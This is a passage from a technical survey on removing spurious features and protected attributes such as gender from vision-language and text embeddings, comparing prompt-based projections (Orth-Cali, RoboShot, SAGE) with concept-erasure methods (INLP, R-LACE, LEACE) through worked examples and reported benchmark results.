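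Orth-Cali also helped the larger model, ViT-L/14. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% to 68.8%, while average accuracy rose only from 84.4% to 84.5%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to 76.1%. These were strong results at the time for a method that used no images. The best method that trained on labelled images, a small network called a contrastive adapter, reached 83.7% on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 and 86.9% with ViT-L/14.

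The choice of $\lambda$ made little difference. Raising $\lambda$ from 200 to 1,000 increased the ResNet-50 model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.8% to 74.0% and lowered its average accuracy from 80.8% to 78.7%.

On CelebA, calibration alone produced nearly all of the improvement, but on Waterbirds, adding the plain projection $P_0$ to the calibration raised worst-group accuracy by another 18 points. Chuang and colleagues explain the difference by saying that gender is easy to describe in a prompt, while backgrounds are harder and need the projection as a starting point.

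### Prompt span and prompt difference

A small example shows why it matters which subspace the developer removes. Suppose that embeddings have three coordinates. The first is shared by all photo captions, the second is content, such as the kind of bird, and the third is the spurious attribute, positive for water and negative for land. The two background prompts are

$$p_1 = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6), \qquad p_2 = (0.8,\ 0,\ -0.6).$$

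Their sum is $(1.6, 0, 0)$ and their difference is $(0, 0, 1.2)$. The span of the two prompts therefore contains both the shared axis and the attribute axis, while their difference spans only the attribute axis. Projecting the class vector $(0.5, 0.7, 0.5)$ gives different results:

| Subspace removed | Edited vector |
|---|---|
| Span of the two prompts | (0, 0.7, 0) |
| Difference between the prompts | (0.5, 0.7, 0) |

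Both edits remove the attribute completely, but removing the span also deletes the shared coordinate.

Sometimes this is harmless. Let the waterbird vector be $(0.5, 0.7, 0.5)$ and the landbird vector $(0.5, -0.7, -0.5)$, and consider a photo of a waterbird on land at $(0.4, 0.3, -0.8)$. Before any edit, waterbird scores 0.01 and landbird 0.39, so the classifier is wrong. Removing the difference changes the scores to 0.41 and −0.01, and removing the span changes them to 0.21 and −0.21. Either edit corrects the classifier. The margin is 0.42 in both cases because the shared coordinate had added 0.2 to each class's score.

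The ranking can change if the class vectors differ in their shared coordinate. Suppose another class, with vector $(0.8, 0.5, 0.3)$, replaces landbird, and the image is at $(0.9, 0.3, 0.3)$. With the difference removed, the other class wins by 0.87 to 0.66. With the span removed, waterbird wins by 0.21 to 0.15. Removing the span leaves class vectors of $(0, 0.7, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5, 0)$, and rescaling these to length 1 makes them identical, so both classes get the same score for every image. An exact tie is unlikely in real embeddings, which have hundreds of content dimensions, but rescaling a short remainder still magnifies any noise in it.

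A search engine compares one query with many images, so the shared coordinate matters whenever the images differ in it. Suppose the query is $(0.5, 0.7, 0.5)$. If the developer removes the difference, an image at $(0.8, 0.4, 0.4)$ scores 0.68 and one at $(0.2, 0.6, 0.4)$ scores 0.52. Removing the span reverses their ranking, with scores of 0.28 and 0.42.

Removing just one of the two prompts is even riskier. For example, the class vector $(0.9, 0.3, 0.3)$ leans slightly towards water. Its dot product with $p_1$ is 0.9, mostly because of the shared coordinate. Subtracting $0.9\,p_1$ leaves $(0.18, 0.3, -0.24)$, which leans towards land almost as much as the original vector leaned towards water.

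The ResNet-50 results partly fit this explanation. Calibration without $P_0$ comes close to removing only the differences, and it beat plain projection on both benchmarks, by 7.5 points on Waterbirds and 20.2 on CelebA. But the example doesn't explain why removing the span as well helped so much on Waterbirds. The shared part of the bird prompts may have contained something harmful that the pairs did not capture.

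All these edits also assume that words and images agree about the direction. Suppose that water in the background shifts an image embedding by $\delta$. This changes the score of a class $w$ by $w \cdot \delta$. If the developer removes the text direction $t$ (scaled to length 1) from $w$, the change becomes

$$w \cdot \delta - (w \cdot t)(t \cdot \delta).$$

The result is zero when $t$ points along $\delta$. If $t$ is nearly perpendicular to $\delta$, the edit barely changes how the classifier uses the background, even if the class vectors look clean in text space. Paired images can reveal this, as they can for a direction estimated from images.

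### Keeping part of the attribute

In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) build their method on differences between prompts and criticize using the span for the reason above. They mainly address fairness, so their attributes are perceived gender, age and skin tone.

For each group, a language model (GPT-5) inserts the group into the original prompt and writes variants, such as "a photo of a man doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor". Averaging the variants' embeddings and rescaling the result to length 1 gives a prototype for the group. The attribute subspace is the span of the differences between the prototypes, which is a single direction when there are two groups.

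Any embedding $e$ of length 1 splits into a part inside this subspace, with length $a$, and a part perpendicular to it, with length $b$, where $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. Lian and colleagues keep the direction of each part and change only their proportions. The edited vector has length $\alpha$ inside the subspace and $\sqrt{1 - \alpha^2}$ outside it, so it still has length 1. Two quantities then depend on $\alpha$:

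- Leakage, $L = \alpha$, is how much of the attribute remains. It runs from 0 after complete removal to $a$ with no edit.
- Utility loss, $V = 1 - \alpha a - \sqrt{1 - \alpha^2}\,b$, is 1 minus the cosine similarity to the original. It runs from $1 - b$ after complete removal to 0 with no edit.

Reducing one always increases the other. Without data from a task there is no obvious way to weigh them, so Lian and colleagues choose the $\alpha$ that does best under the least favourable weighting. Their formula follows if each quantity is expressed as a fraction of its largest value. The worst case is then the larger of the two fractions, and it is smallest where they are equal:

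$$\frac{\alpha}{a} = \frac{V}{1 - b}.$$

Substituting the definition of $V$ and writing $E = a + (1-b)/a$ gives $b\sqrt{1 - \alpha^2} = 1 - E\alpha$. Squaring both sides produces a quadratic equation, $(E^2 + b^2)\alpha^2 - 2E\alpha + a^2 = 0$, whose smaller root is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{E - b\sqrt{E^2 - a^2}}{E^2 + b^2}.$$

For the vector $(0.5, 0.7, 0.5)$ from the example, rescaled to length 1, $a$ is about 0.50 and $b$ about 0.86. This gives $\alpha^* \approx 0.20$ and an edited vector of about $(0.57, 0.80, 0.20)$, which has a cosine of 0.95 with the original. Removing the attribute completely and rescaling would give $(0.58, 0.81, 0)$, with a cosine of 0.86.

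The edit therefore keeps about 39% of the attribute component in this example. Under the formula, the fraction kept is always between 38% and 50%. It approaches $(3 - \sqrt{5})/2 \approx 0.38$ when the attribute component is small and 0.5 when it makes up nearly the whole vector. That is a lot for a method meant to remove bias, but it matters less if the developer edits both images and text, as Lian and colleagues do for classification. The attribute's contribution to the score is the product of its image and text components, so keeping 39% of each leaves about 15% of the contribution.

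Complete removal is also an optimal trade-off in their sense if only leakage matters. A developer who knows that a logo is never relevant has no reason to keep 38% of it.

The "utility guarantee" in the paper's title is a bound on how much the cosine between an image embedding and a text embedding can change. If both embeddings are like the one in the example, the bound is 0.65, and even with an attribute component of 0.1 it is about 0.12. Changes of that size could easily reorder the classes. Lian and colleagues note that the guarantee concerns the geometry of the embeddings, not accuracy on a task.

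In their tests, the method modestly reduced bias and mostly preserved performance. For each class, they compared how often the classifier recognizes it correctly in each group, and they reported the largest gap between groups. On CelebA, with four groups defined by perceived gender and age, the gap for ViT-L/14 fell from 45.0 to 40.1 points, and F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 54.0 to 56.5. On FACET, a dataset of people in varied scenes, the gap fell from 49.8 to 47.5 points and F1 stayed about the same. On CelebA, editing only the text left a gap of 41.1 points, and editing only the images left 41.7. Replacing GPT-5 with either of two other language models changed the gap by at most 0.3 points.

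### Asking a language model what to remove

The methods described so far require the developer to know which feature is spurious. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduces RoboShot, which uses a language model to identify spurious features. RoboShot also strengthens useful features in addition to removing harmful ones.

For Waterbirds, ChatGPT was asked for the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and it gave answers such as "water background" and "land background". Subtracting the embedding of one answer from that of the other and scaling the result to length 1 gives a harmful direction. A question about the birds' true characteristics produced answers such as "short beak" and "long beak", which give a helpful direction in the same way. Several questions give several directions of each kind, and a matrix decomposition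 turns each kind into a set of perpendicular directions.

RoboShot then edits the image embedding $x$. It projects out each harmful direction $v$ and rescales $x$ to length 1. For each helpful direction $u$, it adds the component that $x$ already has along $u$, which doubles it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{x \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u.$$

Adila and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a landbird over water. The first axis runs from land (negative) to water (positive), and the second from waterbird (negative) to landbird (positive). The image is at $(0.7, 0.3)$, the landbird class at $(-0.4, 0.6)$ and the waterbird class at $(0.4, -0.6)$. The landbird class scores −0.10 and the waterbird class 0.10, so the classifier wrongly labels the image a waterbird.

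Suppose the harmful direction is slightly off, at $(0.9, 0.1)$. Projecting it out moves the image to about $(-0.02, 0.22)$, and the prediction changes to landbird, with a score of 0.14. Doubling the component along an equally imperfect helpful direction, $(0.1, 0.9)$, then moves the image to about $(0, 0.43)$ and raises the landbird score to 0.26. (These figures leave out the rescaling.) The edit can leave some of the background in the embedding, as long as what remains is small compared with the evidence about the bird.

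#### What the theory assumes

Adila and colleagues prove bounds on how well this works on average. They assume every embedding is a weighted sum of $k$ perpendicular concepts, each harmful, helpful or neutral. Neutral concepts have random weights with mean zero. Each direction obtained from the language model has a fixed weight $\gamma$ on the concept it is meant to capture, and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ on every other concept.

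Let $\alpha_s$ be the image's original weight on a harmful concept. After the edit, the size of its expected weight is at most

$$|\alpha_s|\left(\frac{(k-1)\,\sigma^2}{\gamma_s^2} + \sum_{t \neq s} \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma_t^2}\right),$$

where the sum runs over the other harmful and helpful directions. For a helpful concept with original weight $\alpha_r$, the expected weight is at least

$$\left(1 + \frac{\gamma_r^2}{\gamma_r^2 + (k-1)\,\sigma^2}\right)\alpha_r.$$

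The second bound also requires the harmful weights to be zero or negative. With no noise, the harmful weight becomes zero and the helpful one doubles.

The harmful bound depends heavily on the number of concepts. With 100 concepts and noise whose standard deviation is a tenth of $\gamma$, its first term is $99 \times 0.01 = 0.99$, so the theorem no longer guarantees a useful reduction. With noise of a hundredth of $\gamma$, the same term is about 0.01. The theory also assumes that the language model has identified the right concepts, so the bounds don't cover cases where it labels a useful feature spurious and RoboShot removes it. They also don't cover a "helpful" answer that is correlated with the background, because the theory assumes random noise.

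#### Results and ablations

Adila and colleagues tested RoboShot on CLIP and two similar image-text models, ALIGN and AltCLIP. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Zero-shot | RoboShot |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9% (80.7%) | 54.4% (82.0%) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3% (88.7%) | 45.2% (79.9%) |
| ALIGN | 50.3% (72.0%) | 41.0% (50.9%) |
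| AltCLIP | 35.8% (90.1%) | 54.8% (78.5%) |

Worst-group accuracy improved in three of the four models, but average accuracy fell in two of those, by about 9 and 12 points. In ALIGN both fell, and the average dropped to 50.9%, which is close to guessing. On CelebA, RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy by 6 to 8 points in three models and lowered it by 2.5 points in AltCLIP.

Most of the benefit came from removing harmful directions. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, removal alone reached 50.4% and boosting alone only 30.2%. On chest X-rays, with a medical variant of CLIP, removal raised worst-group accuracy from 28.9% to 41.8%, while boosting alone lowered it to 21.8%. Boosting seems safe mainly when combined with removal, and a developer who wants a cautious edit could leave it out. ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds is an exception, since removal alone reached 35.8% and adding the boost gave another 9 points.

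The quality of the language model mattered too. Adila and colleagues repeated the ViT-B/32 tests on four datasets with three weaker models, Flan-T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA. On the worst group, RoboShot beat the zero-shot baseline in only six of the twelve cases, tied in one and did worse in five, although they write that it still outperformed the baseline. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 32.4% to 39.9% with the weaker models, compared with 54.4% with ChatGPT. All of these models are now old, and the small differences that Lian and colleagues found between recent ones suggest that writing the prompts is no longer the hard part. But the models Lian and colleagues tested only had to reword a known attribute, whereas RoboShot's has to guess which attribute is spurious.

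Adila and colleagues also tried a simple alternative, writing the background into the class descriptions, as in "waterbird with land background", so that every group had its own prompt. On Waterbirds, this lowered worst-group accuracy from 27.3% to 10.4% for ViT-L/14 and from 50.3% to 5.8% for ALIGN.

### How the methods fared in later tests

Several groups have since used these methods as baselines. Their results should be compared with care, because even the unedited classifier's score varies widely between papers. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for the same encoder, ViT-L/14. TIE*, a 2025 method, uses spurious prompts to predict each image's background, then moves the image embeddings along directions taken from those prompts.

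| Test | Zero-shot | Orth-Cali | RoboShot | TIE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | 45.3% | 68.8% | | |
| Adila and colleagues | 27.3% | | 45.2% | |
| SAGE (2025) | 27.6% | | 48.1% | 39.1% |
| Density-Aware Translation (2026) | 31.9% | 58.9% | 45.2% | 61.6% |

The zero-shot scores span 18 points, and differently worded class prompts are a likely cause. TIE*'s scores differ by 22.5 points between the two papers that tested it. Comparing different methods' scores across papers is therefore nearly meaningless, and a method's gain over the zero-shot classifier in the same paper is a better guide.

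By that measure, Orth-Cali held up on Waterbirds. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the source of the figures in the last row, reports a gain of 27 points with ViT-L/14, compared with 23.5 in the original paper. With ResNet-50, the gain was 25.5 points, from 35.4% to 60.8%, compared with 34.4 in the original. The improvement is real, but it is unlikely to reach the 74.0% reported in 2023.

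On CelebA the evidence is much weaker. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found a gain of 4.3 points with ViT-L/14 but losses of 0.6 with ResNet-50 and 1.0 with ViT-B/32. In the original paper, ResNet-50 had gained 6.3 points. Lian and colleagues found that Orth-Proj and Orth-Cali narrowed the largest recognition gap on CelebA from 45.0 points to 42.1 and 42.4. But F1 fell from 54.0 to 49.3 and 50.1, and the average gap across the two classes widened slightly.

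The worst result comes from a classifier trained on concept scores. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) compute CLIP's similarity between an image and each concept in a named list, then train a small classifier on these scores. The classifier learns the correlation between hair colour and gender from the training data, so its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 23.9% before any edit. Orth-Proj raised this to 32.0%, while Orth-Cali cut it to 11.4%. On Waterbirds, Orth-Proj raised worst-group accuracy from 46.5% to 58.8%, and Orth-Cali raised it to 64.1%.

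Kazmierczak and colleagues' own edit sets the classifier's weights for spurious concepts to zero after training. It reached 68.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA. The standard deviations were 10 and 12 points, so its lead over Orth-Cali on Waterbirds could be due to chance. A method that trains with group labels did better on CelebA, at 47.2%.

RoboShot has had mixed results in later tests. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that it lowered worst-group accuracy from 44.8% to 32.8% on COVID-19 chest X-rays and from 18.1% to 10.9% on satellite images with 62 classes. The X-ray figures look noisy, since 13 correct answers out of 29 would give 44.83%. In the same tests, however, RoboShot beat Orth-Cali on CelebA with all three CLIP models.

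#### Choosing a prompt instead of editing

*SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works without naming the spurious feature. It starts with 80 general templates, such as "a photo of a [class]". For each image and template, it computes the image's similarity to every class and subtracts the lowest from the highest. It then classifies the image using the template with the largest difference.

They argue that a spurious feature pulls the image towards the wrong class and so narrows the gap between the classes, so a wide gap indicates a less biased prompt. This can fail when the background dominates the embedding, because the template with the widest gap may then be the one that relies on the background most. Ye and colleagues do find that templates with wider gaps tend to have better worst-group accuracy, but they checked this only on CelebA.

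They report worst-group accuracy averaged over five encoders:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.7% | 75.3% |
| TIE* | 38.4% | 69.8% |
| Random template | 40.1% | 74.9% |
| RoboShot | 41.5% | 79.5% |
| SAGE | 44.9% | 80.6% |

SAGE scored highest by a small margin, although RoboShot was slightly better with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds. The random template is the most informative row, because on Waterbirds it did almost as well as RoboShot and had a much higher average accuracy (87.8% compared with 71.4%). Before crediting a projection with a gain of a few points, a developer should therefore check how much the score changes when only the wording of the class prompts changes.

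#### Adding reference images

The method with the highest scores uses images. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues collect a small reference set for each group and measure how isolated a new image is from it. Their measure $D$ compares the image's distance to its neighbours in the set with the neighbours' distances to one another. It is near 1 for a typical member of the group and larger for an outlier. They divide the image's similarity to the group's prompt by $D^\lambda$, after adding a tiny constant to $D$. They then choose the class with the best adjusted score, where an average over each class's groups also counts as a score.

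On Waterbirds, this method, called DAT, reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.3% with ViT-L/14 and 75.1% with ResNet-50. A variant that uses prompts to predict the background of the reference images reached 79.8% and 63.7%.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe the method as zero-shot because it trains nothing, but it uses far more information than Orth-Cali or RoboShot. On Waterbirds, DAT uses 56 reference images per group, which includes every training photo of a waterbird on land. Even the variant needs the images' class labels. With $\lambda = 10$, the value used for DAT on Waterbirds, a $D$ of 1.1 divides the similarity by 2.6, so the distance to labelled images can easily outweigh the text. A developer who has such images could also use them to estimate the direction directly or to train a probe, so it is fairer to compare DAT with those methods. Orth-Cali is still a reasonable first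 attempt when the background is easy to describe and the developer has enough labelled test images to see whether the worst group has improved.

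## Erasing a labelled concept from a shared encoder

A direction taken from prompts may not match how a spurious feature shifts the embeddings of real images. A developer who has images labelled for the feature can compute an edit to the embeddings that prevents any linear predictor of the feature from beating a constant guess on those images. The edit needs no labels for any other task, so the publisher of a shared encoder can apply it without knowing what others will build.

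### Linear guardedness and equal averages

Let $z$ be 1 if an image has the concept and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the share of images that have it. A linear predictor gives each embedding a score $b + w \cdot x$, and a loss function measures how far the score is from the label. The embeddings linearly guard the concept if no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant score, whichever convex loss one chooses. (A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and the loss used in logistic regression are both convex.)

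This definition comes from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which proves that it is equivalent to a much simpler condition, that the average embedding is the same with and without the concept. The proof for a binary concept takes two steps. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the two averages.

**Equal averages imply guardedness.** Because the loss is convex, any linear predictor's average loss in each group is at least the loss at its average score for that group. These average scores are $b + w \cdot \mu_1$ and $b + w \cdot \mu_0$. If $\mu_1 = \mu_0$, the two scores are equal, and a predictor that always outputs that score does at least as well as the original.

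**Guardedness implies equal averages.** Suppose the averages differ by $d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. For squared error, the best constant score is $p$, with an average loss of $p(1-p)$. Now tilt the score slightly towards $d$, using $p + \varepsilon\, d \cdot (x - m)$, where $m$ is the average of all embeddings. The average loss becomes

$$p(1-p) - 2\varepsilon\, p(1-p) \lVert d \rVert^2 + \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[(d \cdot (x-m))^2\big].$$

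For a small enough positive $\varepsilon$, the second term outweighs the third, so this linear predictor outperforms the constant one. Embeddings with different averages therefore can't guard the concept.

The second step uses the covariance of the embedding with the label, which is $s = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. This covariance is zero exactly when the averages are equal. If an edit multiplies embeddings by a matrix $P$ and adds a constant, the new covariance is $Ps$, so the edit guards the concept exactly when $Ps = 0$. For a binary concept, $s$ is a single vector, so the edit has to remove only one dimension. With $k$ categories, the differences between the $k$ averages span at most $k - 1$ dimensions.

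The guarantee covers a classifier's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose half of the images have a logo. On some axis, every image without a logo has the value 0, while 90% of those with one have the value 1 and the other 10% have the value −9. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression gives every image the same score. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of the images correctly. The example is extreme, but it shows that a developer should measure accuracy as well as check the averages.

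### Iterative nullspace projection

The first widely used method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works by trial and error. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced it with this procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the embeddings.
2. Project out the classifier's weight vector, so that this classifier no longer works.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the majority class.

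For a binary concept, each round removes one dimension. The method usually needs many rounds because the classifier's weights are a filter, and projecting out a filter leaves much of the feature in the embeddings.

The four photos used earlier to compare filters and patterns are at $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$ without a logo and at $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$ with one. Projecting out the filter, $(1, -2)$, puts all four on the line through the origin and $(2, 1)$. The photos without a logo are then at 0 and 1 times $(2, 1)$, and those with one are at 0.4 and 1.4 times $(2, 1)$. The averages are 0.5 and 0.9, so a second classifier can still use the difference. The second round removes $(2, 1)$, the only direction left, and with it all information about brightness. Projecting out the pattern removed the logo in one round and kept some of the brightness information.

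Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on vectors for 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier could separate male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds. The equivalence proved above means that removing a single direction is enough to stop linear prediction of a binary label. Ravfogel and colleagues took the number of rounds as evidence that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender, but much of that number probably reflects how INLP chooses the directions it removes.

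Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that projecting out the difference between the group averages just once gave linear guarding comparable to 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP scored better on WEAT, a test of stereotyped associations between words. However, most of INLP's effects came after it had achieved linear guarding, so they may come from removing extra dimensions rather than from finding more of the concept.

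### Adversarial linear erasure

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, replaced the sequence of classifiers with a game between two players. One chooses a classifier $\theta$ to make the loss small, and the other chooses an orthogonal projection $P$ that removes $k$ dimensions to make the loss large:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_i \ell(z_i,\ \theta \cdot P x_i).$$

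If the classifier is a linear regression and the data are centred, projecting out $s$ solves the game exactly with $k = 1$. The best regression then does no better than predicting a constant. INLP's first direction is $S^{-1}s$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The two directions generally differ, so INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary.

For logistic regression, the 2022 paper gives no exact solution. Orthogonal projections are hard to search over because a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection. The paper's method, R-LACE, allows such mixtures and alternates between improving the classifier and improving the matrix. The developer chooses $k$, and the paper recommends the smallest value that maximizes the loss. By the equal-averages result, $k = 1$ is enough for a binary concept.

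### LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) satisfies $Ps = 0$ while changing the embeddings as little as possible on average. Its general formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} Q\, W (x - m).$$

Here $W = S^{-1/2}$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the embeddings so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. $Q$ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the whitened covariances with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. For a binary concept there is only one covariance vector $s$, so $Q = W s s^\top W / (s^\top S^{-1} s)$, and the formula simplifies to

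$$r(x) = x - s\, \frac{s^\top S^{-1}(x - m)}{s^\top S^{-1} s}.$$

In the formula, the filter $S^{-1}s$ measures how much of the concept an embedding contains, and the edit subtracts that amount along $s$, the direction of the pattern. The edit is therefore an oblique projection. An orthogonal projection would use the same direction for measuring and subtracting.

For example, suppose that an embedding has two centred coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.6. Only the first coordinate has any covariance with the concept, so $s = (0.3, 0)$. Then

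$$S^{-1}s = \frac{0.3}{0.64}\,(1,\ -0.6), \qquad s^\top S^{-1} s = \frac{0.09}{0.64},$$

and the formula subtracts $x_1 - 0.6x_2$ from the first coordinate:

| Edit | Result | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | $(0,\ x_2)$ | 1 |
| LEACE | $(0.6x_2,\ x_2)$ | 0.64 |

The change made by LEACE is the average of $(x_1 - 0.6x_2)^2$, which is $1 - 0.72 + 0.36 = 0.64$. Both edits erase the concept, because $Ps = 0$ requires only that the output no longer depend on $x_1$. The first coordinate can still be nonzero, and LEACE sets it to the best linear estimate of $x_1$ from $x_2$. This doesn't reintroduce the concept, because $x_2$ has no covariance with it.

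In the example with the four photos, LEACE maps both dark photos to $(0.5, 0)$ and both bright ones to $(2.5, 1)$. The logo no longer makes a difference, but the brightness shift is still $(2, 1)$. Projecting out the pattern orthogonally had reduced that shift to $(0, 1)$.

LEACE's advantage is for components that aren't retrained after the edit, such as an existing probe, a zero-shot classifier or the later layers of a network. In the two-coordinate example, both edits leave only the information in $x_2$, so a linear probe trained from scratch without regularization would make the same predictions from either edited embedding.

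#### How many dimensions each method removes

| Method | Dimensions removed for a binary concept | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | One per round, often dozens in total | Each classifier's weights miss part of the concept |
| R-LACE | $k$, chosen by the developer | One is enough |
| Projecting out the difference in averages | One | The averages differ along one direction |
| LEACE | One | As above, but with the smallest average change |

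The gap between LEACE and INLP grows when a concept has many categories. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, which has 18 categories, from the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 of the 768 dimensions, while INLP removed 360, nearly half, in 20 rounds. After INLP, a linear classifier could still predict part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common category.

Even a single exact erasure can remove too much of an embedding when the concept is a long list of measurements. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis et al., 2026) gives an example with a four-dimensional embedding and a four-dimensional concept, where the correlations between matching parts are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. Exact linear erasure has to remove all four dimensions, including the two that are only weakly related to the concept. The paper's alternative removes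 only directions whose correlation exceeds a threshold, which keeps the two weakly related dimensions but no longer guarantees exact linear erasure.

#### Costs in practice

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of short biographies, with gender as the concept and profession as the task. The accuracy of an existing profession classifier fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often it correctly recognized each profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After they refitted the classifier to the edited embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE makes the average embeddings for men and women equal across all biographies, but not necessarily within each profession, so a refitted classifier can still use gender there. The gap after refitting is more relevant for a shared encoder, because most users will fit their own classifiers.

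A harder test was to erase part of speech at every layer of several language models. For LLaMA 7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an orthogonal projection that also erases the concept. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. Some of the increase is unavoidable because a language model needs part-of-speech information, but SAL's additional increase over LEACE comes from damage that erasing the concept does not require.

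The oblique projection can lengthen vectors. In the two-coordinate example, LEACE maps $(0, 1)$ to $(0.6, 1)$, which is 17% longer. This growth, repeated over many layers, made some models fail. Belrose and colleagues fixed this problem by mixing the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection. Any such mixture still satisfies $Ps = 0$.

In CLIP, rescaling embeddings to length 1 after the edit can make the group averages differ again. For zero-shot classification, the developer can skip rescaling the image embedding because its length doesn't affect which class scores highest. In image search, the length affects the ranking, so the developer should recheck the group averages after rescaling.

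If every new input came with a label for the concept, subtracting the difference between its group's average and the overall average would be a still smaller edit. In the two-coordinate example, with groups of equal size, this would reduce the mean squared change from 0.64 to 0.36. A shared encoder usually gets unlabelled inputs, so its publisher has to use the ordinary formula, which needs labels only for fitting.

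### From the fitting data to new data

The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to compute $m$, $S$ and $s$. For new images, $s$ is an estimate, so the edit removes a slightly wrong direction.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, estimate how much of the concept remains. In whitened coordinates, each coordinate of the estimated difference between the averages has an error with variance of about $1/(n\,p(1-p))$, where $n$ is the number of fitting images. LEACE removes the estimated direction, but the part of the error perpendicular to it, in the other $d - 1$ dimensions, remains. The squared length of the remaining difference is therefore about

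$$\frac{d - 1}{n\, p(1-p)}.$$

If the concept's signal is strong compared with this error, the remainder doesn't depend on how strong the signal was. It grows with the dimension, shrinks with the number of images, and is larger for rare concepts.

He and colleagues also convert the remainder into an approximate upper limit for a linear attacker, meaning a classifier that someone trains to recover the concept. They use AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random one without it, so that guessing gives 0.5. For 768-dimensional embeddings, their formula gives these limits:

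| Fitting images | Concept in 50% of images | Concept in 5% of images |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

A real attacker would usually do worse because it also has to estimate the remaining direction from limited data. But a developer with 500 photos of rulers among 10,000 images can't assume the erasure will hold on new photos.

He and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings of CelebA faces from four encoders. A linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time, which follows from the formula and is not evidence about new faces. On held-out faces, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder. This leak is small and roughly matches the estimate for a fitting set of about 93,000 images. Small neural networks, however, reached 0.863 to 0.903.

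### The "lipstick on a pig" objection

Neural networks can recover the concept because groups with equal averages can still differ in the rest of their distributions. Suppose images with a ruler are split evenly between −1 and 1 on some axis, and images without one are at 0. Both groups average 0, but a classifier that can use distance from 0 will identify every image with a ruler.

Gonen and Goldberg raised this kind of objection in 2019. After testing edited word vectors, they concluded that the edits were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it", and that nobody should rely on them for gender-neutral models. Those edits did not even guarantee linear guardedness, so INLP answered part of the objection. But after 35 rounds of INLP, a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

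Ravfogel and colleagues reply that this was to be expected, since INLP is only meant to stop linear classifiers. That is a fair defence of the method, but it limits what the publisher of a shared encoder can claim. The guarantee covers linear probes and ordinary zero-shot classifiers, but not small neural networks, clustering or nearest-neighbour search. Even a chain of linear classifiers can fall outside it. Belrose and colleagues point out that the probabilities from one multiclass logistic regression can leak the concept to a second classifier trained on them, because converting scores to probabilities is a nonlinear step.

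How much the remaining information matters depends on the purpose. For privacy, any successful attack is a failure, but a spurious feature matters only if a classifier trained on some other task would use what remains of it. A nonlinear classifier may learn to use a leftover logo if the logo predicts the label in its training data. Anyone who trains one on edited embeddings should therefore test it on images where the logo and the label disagree.

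### Nonlinear erasers

Full protection would require the edited embedding to be statistically independent of the concept, so that its whole distribution, not just its average, is the same whether or not the concept is present. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, this is intractable in general unless useful information is also destroyed. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find it.

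Early nonlinear methods had narrower aims. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) runs the adversarial game after mapping the embeddings into a larger space of nonlinear features. This stops classifiers that are linear in those features, but often fails against classifiers that use a different set. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to predict the concept, uses its gradients to move each embedding towards the network's decision boundary, and repeats the process. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, returned to projections but chose one that makes the groups' distributions match. They argue that a nonlinear edit may damage information unrelated to the concept.

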